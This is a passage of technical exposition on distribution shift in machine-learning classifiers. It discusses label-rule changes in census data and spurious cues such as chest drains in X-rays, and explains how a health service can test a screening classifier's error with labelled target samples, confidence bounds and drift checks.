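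The evidence for the difference is limited. Syed and Yasaei trained the system three times, and the counts include the same alarms from each repetition. The rate without a pulse signal exceeded 5% in two of the three repetitions, and in the worst one its confidence interval ran from 3.8% to 18.1%. The figures describe only silenced alarms, so they don't show that a genuine alarm is more likely to be silenced when the pulse signal is missing.

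The guarantee covered only the average, so the result does not contradict it. A separate guarantee for recordings without a pulse signal would need more data. With 59 thresholds, certifying a 5% limit takes at least 138 silenced alarms, even if none of them is genuine. Syed and Yasaei had 1,555 labelled alarms for choosing a threshold, and only about 94 of those would lack a pulse signal. A hospital could instead leave all such alarms on, which would add little noise because they are uncommon.

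Syed and Yasaei also trained a second score to detect poor or missing signals. This score was lower when the pulse signal was missing, but requiring a high score before silencing an alarm did not improve the results. They found the difference in risk by splitting the test results by which signals were present. This was the only grouping the public data allowed, so differences between hospitals or monitor manufacturers could have gone unnoticed.

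### When the same record has a different label

Reweighting the source data corrects for a change in inputs, but not for a change in the label rule. Liu, Wang and colleagues investigated how much each change matters for tabular data in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (2023). They trained classifiers on data from one state, city or year and tested them on another. Following *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023), they compared losses on records that occur in both groups to estimate how much of each drop in accuracy came from each change.

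| Task | Source and target | Drop in accuracy | Share due to label-rule change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Moved house in the past year | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
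| Severe traffic accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income above $50,000 | Younger to older Californians | 11.2 points | 0% |

Label-rule change accounted for more than half of the drop in 87% of the pairs with a drop of more than 8 points. The paper's introduction gives 80% for pairs in which it was the main cause. The paper reports 169 as both the number of pairs studied and the number with a large drop, so it does not establish how often a large drop occurred.

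These findings appear to conflict with the Census fairness test by Chen and colleagues because the two studies measured different things. Chen and colleagues tested how the distributions differed, and their results suggested that states differ mostly in their features and that changes over time are mostly in the labels. Liu and colleagues tested which differences had reduced accuracy. Inputs can change a lot without making a classifier less accurate, while a smaller change in the label rule can reduce its accuracy.

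In the California example, the change in inputs accounts for only about 1.1 points of the 10.3-point drop. Someone who assumed covariate shift and corrected for the inputs might therefore have expected a drop of about 1.1 points, well within a 5-point limit. Liu and colleagues traced much of the rest to college-educated people in jobs such as management, finance and education. They guessed that language mattered, because most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish and the records did not include English proficiency. Adding English proficiency to the data reduced the drop to 2.1 points.

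English proficiency played the same role as smoking did in the earlier hospital example, but adding it did not noticeably help a classifier moved from California to South Dakota. Which variable to add depends on the target, and Liu and colleagues needed labelled target data to find it.

For the mixture shift in the last row of the table, Liu and colleagues drew 80% of the source from younger Californians and 80% of the target from older ones. This raised the share of older people by 60 percentage points. By the mixture formula, the 11.2-point drop in accuracy implies that the classifier's error was about 19 points higher on older people (0.6 × 18.7 = 11.2). A developer who had measured the error separately for each age group could have predicted the drop without target labels.

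Liu and colleagues suggest that changes in the label rule are common in tables because tables omit relevant variables. An image or a passage of text more often contains everything a person needs to label it. *When Shift Happens* (2025) attributes distribution shift to confounding, in which a variable affects both the inputs and the outcome. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) offers a statistical test for whether performance has changed substantially in any subgroup, with separate versions for changes in the inputs and in the label rule.

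The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the study to 8 datasets and 172 pairs. Label-rule changes were again the most common, and robust training methods did no better than ordinary ones. The same four researchers carried out both studies, so this is not an independent replication.

### Cues that predict the label in only one group

The scanner mark in earlier examples was invented, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found a similar cue in a public dataset of 112,120 chest X-rays. They examined a classifier that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, and 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had one.

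The classifier's c-statistic was 0.94 for pneumothorax cases with a drain and only 0.77 for those without. The cases without a drain matter most, because an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening and a treated one is usually benign. The overall c-statistic was 0.87, close to the published result for this type of classifier. Testing on more X-rays with the same share of drains would have confirmed that figure without revealing the gap. The 0.77 figure would be a better guide to performance in an emergency department where doctors have not yet treated the patients.

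A radiologist discovered the problem by looking through the classifier's mistakes and noticing that many of the missed pneumothorax cases had no drain. Automatic clustering could also have pointed to it. In a cluster with few errors, 84% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain, compared with 17% in a cluster with many errors.

In this case the cue was absent from the patients who mattered, but a cue can do more harm if its relationship with the label reverses. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simulation in which a classifier can use an object's shape or its colour. In one setting, colour agreed with the label in 98% of training cases and disagreed with it in 98% of test cases. A classifier trained in the ordinary way reached nearly 99% accuracy on the training distribution but only 14% on the test distribution. A classifier that used only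 shape was about 85% accurate on both.

Source error is a poor guide to choosing between these two classifiers. The ordinary one has about 1% source error, so it would seem to meet a 10% limit even with a 5-point allowance for the loss gap, but its actual gap is about 85 points. The shape classifier has almost no gap, but its 15% error is too high for either group, so a health service with a 10% limit should reject both.

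A classifier may use an unreliable cue even when a reliable one would be enough. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) proved in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* that standard training of linear classifiers can fail this way even on tasks that are easy to learn. So doctors' ability to diagnose a disease from the lesion alone is not evidence that the classifier does the same.

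Matching the groups' features can make the problem worse. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared methods on Waterbirds, CelebA and a version of Colored MNIST, with few unlabelled target cases. Most existing methods generalised poorly, and some did worse than ordinary training on the source. The paper attributes this to methods such as domain-adversarial training, which may match the groups on backgrounds, gender or colours instead of the features that determine the label. As in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, a small distance between the matched features and a low source error would then wrongly suggest a low target error.

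### When source accuracy stops predicting target accuracy

Developers might hope to avoid these assumptions by extrapolating from earlier classifiers. Suppose one classifier had 12% source error and 18% target error, and another had 8% and 12%. For a classifier with 5% source error, a line through these two points predicts 7.5% target error, which the health service would accept.

Some evidence supports such predictions. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports a strong correlation between source and target accuracy across a wide range of models. The correlation appeared in variants of two standard image datasets, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and in satellite images, wildlife photographs and a synthetic task of estimating an object's position. It was weaker in other cases, including some artificially corrupted images and Camelyon17, a set of tissue images.

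This linear relation summarises how typical models behave, whereas the weak modulus of transfer gives the worst case among all classifiers with a given source error. A classifier that relies on the scanner mark could be far from the line. The loss gap can also be large even when the correlation is strong. In the experiment with younger and older Californians, a straight line explained 84% of the variation in target accuracy between models, yet accuracy fell by 11.2 points.

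Liu and colleagues found a much weaker relation between source and target accuracy when most of the drop in accuracy came from changes in how labels depend on features. R² was 0.19 for income predictions in Puerto Rico, 0.51 for taxi rides in Bogotá, and 0.04 for accidents in Oregon, where source accuracy was almost useless for predicting which model would do best.

#### Using agreement instead of labels

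Fitting the line normally requires target labels. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) describes a way to fit it without them for neural networks. When source and target accuracy have a strong linear relation, source and target agreement between pairs of networks follow nearly the same line. Developers can measure agreement without labels, so they can fit the line to agreement and use it to predict target accuracy.

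A weak linear relation in agreement can also serve as a warning, because in the paper's experiments agreement had one whenever accuracy did. Both relations were weak on Camelyon17 and on a version of the wildlife dataset iWildCam. Miller and colleagues report a strong correlation on iWildCam, so the result for a dataset can depend on the models or on how researchers run the test.

The warning is less reliable when models use spurious cues. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) found that accuracy on one subpopulation then follows a moon-shaped curve when plotted against accuracy on another. Agreement also follows a curve, but a higher one, so a developer who used agreement to estimate accuracy would overestimate the classifier's accuracy on the target. Without spurious correlations, agreement and accuracy matched almost perfectly.

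#### When the relation reverses

The more accurate of two models on the source can even be the less accurate one on the target. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that incorrect labels and nuisance features (inputs with no useful information about the label) can together be enough to make the correlation between source and target accuracy negative.

This might happen, for example, in a linear classifier for disease. To fit patients with incorrect labels, training may give weight to irrelevant measurements that happen to set those patients apart. This does little harm in the source group if the measurements barely vary there, but if they vary widely in the target group, they can change many patients' scores and cause wrong decisions. Sanyal and colleagues prove a lower bound on target error for a linear model and identify the conditions on the label noise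 and nuisance features that make the bound large.

If the correlation is negative, the candidate with the lowest source error will probably do badly on the target. The health service could not detect this from source data. It would need some target labels, or at least another group in which the relevant features behave differently.

#### What a benchmark can reveal

Whether accuracy seems to transfer depends on which groups a benchmark includes. If a cue predicts the same label in all of them, models that rely on it will do well everywhere, and source and target accuracy may rise together. That result provides no evidence about accuracy in a group where the cue is absent or reversed.

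*Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) illustrates this with Colored MNIST. Standard training methods do well when tested on either of the two groups that share the usual link between colour and label, but poorly on the third, where the link reverses. Averaging the three results would partly hide this failure.

The paper then adds a fourth group. If colour has its usual direction in that group, accuracy on the worst group remains far below the median. If the direction is reversed, the worst group's accuracy is much closer to the median, and the same methods look fairly robust instead of fragile, because the training data now also contain a group with the reversed cue.

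A health service should therefore ask whether the test groups differ in the ways that its own patients might.

### Transfer between groups that are far apart

A classifier can work well on both groups even when the measured distance between them is large. In the simulation with shape and colour, colour agrees with the label in 98% of cases in one group and 2% in the other. The total variation distance between the groups is therefore at least 96 percentage points, but the shape classifier has about 85% accuracy in both. The distance includes the change in colour, which this classifier doesn't use.

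Training can exploit this without bringing the groups closer together. The 2026 domain adaptation paper that reported poor results for feature matching proposes a method that prepares for a range of plausible targets instead of trying to match input distributions. It reports accuracy gains over ordinary training of 38.9% on Waterbirds, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on Colored MNIST.

Liu and colleagues made five comparisons using data about real people, from datasets that researchers commonly use to study demographic differences. In each one, they trained a classifier on the largest group defined by sex and race and tested it on the smallest. In one dataset, the source was white men and the target was non-white women.

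Relative regret is the gap between the transferred classifier's error on the target group and the lowest error any classifier in the class achieves there, as a percentage of that lowest error. If the best classifier for the target has 10% error and the transferred one has 11%, the relative regret is 10%. Relative regret was small in all five comparisons, which suggests that much the same label rule worked for both groups.

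A bound based on the HΔH-divergence is useless if sex and race are among the inputs and the hypothesis class is flexible enough to separate the two groups completely.

Low regret doesn't guarantee a low error, though, because even the best classifier for non-white women could exceed the health service's limit.

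## Checking the bound with labelled target data

If a health service can get labels for some of its own patients, it can test the screening classifier on those patients. The test doesn't rely on the assumptions behind the earlier bounds, so it can also show that a bound is wrong.

### Accepting or rejecting the classifier

The procedure has four steps:

1. Before seeing any labels, fix the highest acceptable error, the confidence level and the number of patients to label.
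2. Draw that many patients at random from those on whom the service will use the classifier, and have clinicians establish the true label for each.
3. Count the classifier's mistakes and calculate an upper confidence limit on its error.
4. Accept the classifier if the limit is no higher than the acceptable error.

With 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality limits the target error to at most the observed error plus √(ln 20 / (2n)), where n is the number of labels. A limit of 10% takes 600 labels if the classifier is wrong on 5% of the sample, and 150 if it makes no mistakes.

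Hoeffding's inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1, so it requires more labels than necessary when each prediction is either right or wrong. In that case, the number of mistakes in a random sample follows a binomial distribution, and the service can calculate the limit exactly. A classifier with 10% error would get 29 patients in a row right with probability 0.9²⁹, or 4.7%. If the screening classifier gets 29 in a row right, the service can therefore be 95% confident that the classifier's error is below 10%. If the observed error is 5%, reaching the same conclusion takes 120 labels with the exact calculation, compared with 600 using Hoeffding's inequality.

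A small sample takes little labelling, but with so few examples the exact test usually rejects a good classifier. The table shows how often a classifier with a true error of 5% would pass.

| Labels | Most mistakes allowed | Chance of passing with 5% true error |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 0 | 23% |
| 120 | 6 | 61% |
| 300 | 21 | 95% |

A service that expects about 5% error should therefore plan for about 300 labels.

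A hospital shouldn't keep adding labels until the classifier passes. Suppose it first labels 29 patients and accepts the classifier if there are no mistakes. Otherwise, it labels 17 more and accepts if there is only one mistake among all 46. Either rule alone keeps the chance of accepting a classifier with 10% error below the intended 5%, but using both raises it to 7.2%.

With 120 labels, the service can accept the classifier if it makes at most 6 mistakes. If it makes 19 or more, the service can be 95% confident that the error is above 10%, in which case any bound below 10% rested on a false assumption. A classifier that makes 7 to 18 mistakes fails the test, but this doesn't establish whether its error is above or below 10%, and the service would need a new, larger sample to decide.

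#### Testing several groups

The service may also want to test each group separately. If it tests ten groups at 95% confidence each, and the true error is just above 10% in all of them, the chance of wrongly accepting at least one can be as high as 40%. The Bonferroni correction, which the study of intensive care alarms also used, divides the allowed 5% among the tests, so each group has to pass at 99.5% confidence.

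| Labels needed | One group | Each of ten groups | Ten groups in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact, no mistakes | 29 | 51 | 510 |
| Exact, 5% observed error | 120 | 240 | 2,400 |
| Hoeffding, 5% observed error | 600 | 1,060 | 10,600 |

The correction at most doubles the number of labels per group. Most of the labelling effort comes from needing a separate sample for each group, and a rare group's sample may be hard to collect.

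### Finding the cause of a gap

Suppose the test shows 14% error on the target, compared with 5% on the source, and the service needs to know what to fix. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, by Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, splits such a gap into three parts by comparing the groups on records that are reasonably common in both.

Let p(x) and q(x) be the shares of source and target patients with record x. The shared group is an imaginary population in which record x has a share proportional to

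p(x) q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

This is large only where both p(x) and q(x) are. The gap is then the sum of three differences:

- the error on the shared group with source labels, minus the source error (changed inputs, on shared records);
- the error on the shared group with target labels, minus its error with source labels (changed labels for the same inputs);
- the target error, minus the error on the shared group with target labels (inputs that are rare or absent at the source).

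For example, suppose the record contains only the patient's age band.

| Age band | Source share | Target share | Shared group | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 60% | 30% | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 50 to 75 | 40% | 40% | 50% | 11% | 17% |
| Over 75 | 0% | 30% | 0% | none measured | 23% |

The source error is 5% and the full target error is 14%. On the shared group, the error is 6% with source labels and 9% with target labels. Changed inputs within the shared group account for 1 point of the 9-point gap, changed labels for 3 points, and patients who are rare or absent at the source for 5 points.

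The repair depends on which part is large. If it is the first, developers can retrain on the source data with more weight on the kinds of patients who are common at the target. If it is the second, they need either new labels from the target or a missing variable that explains why patients with the same record have different outcomes. If it is the third, they should collect labels for the kinds of patients that the source lacks. In the example, the service should start with patients over 75, because lowering their error from 23% to 9% would bring the overall error to 9.8%, within the limit.

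With detailed records, nobody can list every share. Cai and colleagues instead train a discriminator to estimate the probability that a record came from the target rather than the source, assuming equal numbers from each group. They weight each source case by its estimated probability of coming from the target, and each target case by its estimated probability of coming from the source. The weighted average losses estimate the two errors on the shared group. This requires labelled target data, but fewer labels than training a new classifier.

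They tested the method on census data, predicting whether a person is employed.

| Training data | Main cause of the drop | Repair | Target accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia, without education; target Maryland | Changed labels | Add education to the West Virginia data | 61%, 70% |
| Only people up to 25; target all ages | Inputs rare or absent at the source | Add people of all ages | 66%, 73% |
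| Too many people up to 25; target all ages | Changed inputs, with more of the drop on shared records | Reweight the existing data | 69%, 80% |

The researchers created these shifts themselves, for instance by leaving out the education variable, so they knew in advance which fix should work. A hospital would know that the labels had changed but would still have to find out which variable was missing.

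The boundary between the two input parts is also somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on how one defines the shared group. Cai and colleagues tried other definitions, and their overall conclusions changed little.

The method can also show why a repair failed. On satellite images, domain-adversarial training did no better on the target than ordinary training. It reduced the part of the drop in performance due to changed features, but the part due to changed labels for the same features was much larger. Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, where matching the features put sick and healthy patients together, shows how this can happen.

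### Estimating the error before labels arrive

While it waits for labels, the service can estimate the target error by reweighting source cases to resemble its own patients. Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026), in *Entropic Projection Alignment*, do this without estimating how common every possible record is in each group. They choose some summary statistics and look for weights that give the source the same averages as the target. Many sets of weights would do, so they choose the one closest to equal weights, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This keeps a few cases from dominating the estimate. The weight of a source case with summaries Φ(x) is proportional to

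exp(ξ · Φ(x)),

where ξ contains one number per summary, and a computer can find these numbers quickly.

If the only summary is group membership (A or B), the method reproduces the mixture formula. For example, when B grows from 10% to 50% of patients, the method weights each case from B by 5 and each case from A by 5/9, which gives the same 13% target error as before.

With detailed records, the choice of which summaries to match matters. Suppose half of the source patients have a reading of −1 and half have +1, while the target readings are split between −2 and +2. Both groups average zero, so matching the average changes nothing. Yet two cut-off rules could disagree on half of the target patients and none of the source patients. Amoukou and colleagues therefore divide each input and the classifier's prediction into ten ranges and match the share of patients in each range.

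Amoukou and colleagues prove that if the summaries capture every possible disagreement between classifiers, the estimate is off by at most the joint error λ, calculated for the reweighted source and the target. Because λ is unknown, even this estimate can't replace the labelled test.

To explain a shift, the method reweights the source data to match the target on one small set of inputs at a time. It looks for the smallest set that makes the reweighted source resemble the target almost as well as the best set does. This assumes that the shift started in a few variables and that the distribution of the other inputs given those variables (and the label, if the labels have shifted too) hasn't changed. The explanation could be misleading if the service replaced all its monitors and laboratory methods at once.

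Amoukou and colleagues created 292 shifts by splitting three tabular datasets on one input at a time. Their estimates of the average loss were off by about 1 percentage point, and their method detected 76.5% of the shifts that increased the loss, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. When they also changed how common each label was, the error in the estimates rose to 3 to 6 points. Their method still did better than the four others they compared, but an error of that size could be as large as the health service's whole 5-point margin.

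On census data from different states and years, the method detected 97.8% of the harmful shifts. It raised no false alarms, but the test included no harmless shifts that could have caused one, since every shift increased the loss by at least 4 points.

Amoukou and colleagues also used the weights to train a correction to the classifier. In the experiments where both inputs and label frequencies changed, the correction improved target performance by an average of 6% to 18%, depending on the size of the shift. A correction trained on labelled target data improved it by 37% to 50%.

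### What target labels add to training

A few target labels can be especially valuable when several classifiers look equally good at the source. Hanneke and Kpotufe describe this with their strong modulus of transfer. It has two arguments, ε₁ for the target and ε₂ for the source, and one can calculate it as follows:

1. Keep only the classifiers whose target excess error is at most ε₁.
2. Find the lowest source error among them, and keep those whose source error is within ε₂ of it.
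3. Take the largest target excess error among the classifiers that remain.

Consider the lesion and the scanner mark again, with four rules that developers might choose from:

| Rule | Source error | Target error |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion, correct threshold | 0% | 0% |
| Lesion, slightly wrong threshold | 2% | 2% |
| Lesion, badly wrong threshold | 15% | 15% |
| Scanner mark | 0% | 50% |

Suppose the source data exclude every rule with more than 3% source error. The mark rule remains, so the worst target error is 50%. If we instead use only the target data, and they exclude every rule with more than 20% target error, the badly wrong threshold remains and the worst target error is 15%. Using both datasets leaves only the first two rules, so the strong modulus δ(20%, 3%) is 2%.

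Each group provides information that the other lacks. The mark rule gets five random target patients right with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so five labels will probably show that it's wrong. The badly wrong threshold gets all five right 44% of the time, so the same labels often can't rule it out. The source data can, because the threshold is wrong on 15% of source patients.

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that a training method can achieve the strong modulus, up to constants, even when its value isn't known in advance. The method lists the classifiers that the target data can't rule out and those that the source data can't rule out, then picks a classifier on both lists. If the lists don't overlap, it picks the classifier with the lowest source error from a stricter version of the target list. Because the choice always comes from the target list, it is never much worse than a classifier trained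 on the target data alone.

Common ways of combining the data lack this guarantee:

- **Pooling** trains on all the cases together. If a certain record means "healthy" at the source and "sick" at the target, the larger group decides the label.
- **Fine-tuning**, in the form that Hanneke and Kpotufe analyse, keeps the classifiers that do well at the source and uses target data to choose among them. It fails if they all do badly at the target.
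- **Validation** trains one classifier on each group and picks the one with fewer mistakes on further target cases. With few target labels, it can reject an excellent source classifier by chance.

Whichever method the developers use, they need a separate sample for the final test. If they chose a rule because it made no mistakes on certain patients, its results on those patients are partly luck, and the binomial limit no longer applies.

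#### When combining the data doesn't help

Hanneke and Kpotufe prove that the strong modulus offers no gain when both the class and the loss are convex. A class is convex if any weighted average of two of its predictors is also in the class, as with linear predictors. A loss is convex if the loss of an averaged prediction is never more than the average of the individual predictions' losses, as with squared loss. The strong modulus then equals the smaller of ε₁ and the weak modulus at ε₂, so the guarantee is only as good as the one from the better dataset alone.

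For example, suppose developers predict the severity of a disease from lesion size and mark brightness, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. At the source, the two are always equal. At the target, they're independent, and only lesion size matters. A predictor that gives weight 1 − t to lesion size and t to mark brightness is as good as any at the source, but its excess squared error at the target is 2t². If the developers can only establish from target labels that this excess is at most 0.02, t could still be as high as 0.1. Source data can't narrow the range further, because the predictions on them are the same for every t.

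If every predictor had to use either the lesion or the mark, but not both, the class would not be convex. The target labels would then rule out all the mark predictors at once, and source data could determine the best weight on the lesion.

The theorem doesn't cover 0-1 loss, which isn't convex. Developers often train with a convex loss and then evaluate by counting mistakes, and Hanneke and Kpotufe leave the theory of this combination as an open question.

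### Why a small target sample may not save source data

Dwork and colleagues, in their work on rural health services, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. A small labelled target sample does not reduce the number of source cases needed in the worst case for their competitive guarantee, which compares a classifier with the worst rule that fits the sources. Up to constants, this remains true until the number of target labels reaches

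(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where d is the VC dimension, 1 − δ is the confidence and ε is the extra error that the guarantee allows. With d = 100, 95% confidence and ε = 5%, this is about 41,000 labels. With that many, again up to constants, the service could train on the target alone. If every rule that fits the sources makes no mistakes at the target, ε replaces ε² in the formula, and the number falls to about 2,100.

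These numbers are for choosing a classifier from a whole class. Testing one finished classifier still takes only the 29 to 600 labels calculated earlier.

The two results are compatible because the theorem covers the worst case, and target labels can still be useful in other cases. A handful of labels can show that the mark rule fails because it's wrong on half of the target patients. But a guarantee for every possible target also has to cover cases where the labels are noisy and a bad rule is only 5 percentage points worse than the right one. Telling the two rules apart would then take on the order of 1/0.05², or 400, labels.

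The results also measure different things. In the lesion example, the five target labels lower the error that the service can guarantee, but they can't replace the source data it needs to set the threshold. The competitive guarantee doesn't improve when the mark rule is removed, since it allows 50% error at the target with or without the five labels.

A service that suspects a spurious feature therefore has good reason to label a few patients for whom the feature and the genuine sign disagree. Without such a suspicion, it shouldn't assume that a few target labels will make up for a shortage of source data.

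### When to check again

A test result applies to the patient population the service sampled and to the classifier as it was at the time. If the service opens a new site, it should draw a new sample there, because performance can depend on local conditions such as the scanner model. It should also run a new test after retraining the classifier or changing its threshold.

So does any change in measurement, such as new monitors or a different laboratory method, or in the disease definition, such as the move from Sepsis-2 to Sepsis-3.

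Gradual drift is harder to notice. The service can train a discriminator to tell this month's records from those used in the last test. If the discriminator succeeds, the inputs have changed and a new test is worthwhile, although the error may not have risen. If it can't tell them apart, the labels could still have changed, so the service should also test on a fixed schedule. Repeated tests need a correction, just as multiple groups do. For 95% confidence across four quarterly tests, each must pass at 98.75%, which takes 42 labels without a mistake instead of 29.

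The labels a hospital collects in its normal work can bias a check of the bound. Suppose 150 of 1,000 patients are sick, and the classifier refers 60 of them along with 30 healthy patients. It's wrong about 90 sick patients and 30 healthy ones, so its error is 12%. But if only referred patients get a biopsy, and the records list everyone else as healthy, the 90 missed cases count as correct and the error appears to be 3%. Leaving out patients without a biopsy doesn't help, because the error among those referred is 30 out of 90, or 33%. Collecting more labels in the same way wouldn't correct the bias in either case.

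To avoid this, the service has to establish the true label for a random sample of the patients whom the classifier didn't refer. If it follows up 91 of the 910, it can expect to find about 9 missed cases. Each stands for ten among the 910, so together with the 30 false alarms they give an estimated error of 12%. The binomial limit doesn't apply directly to this weighted estimate, but the service can calculate one limit for referred patients and another for the rest, each at 97.5% confidence, and combine them in proportion to group size.
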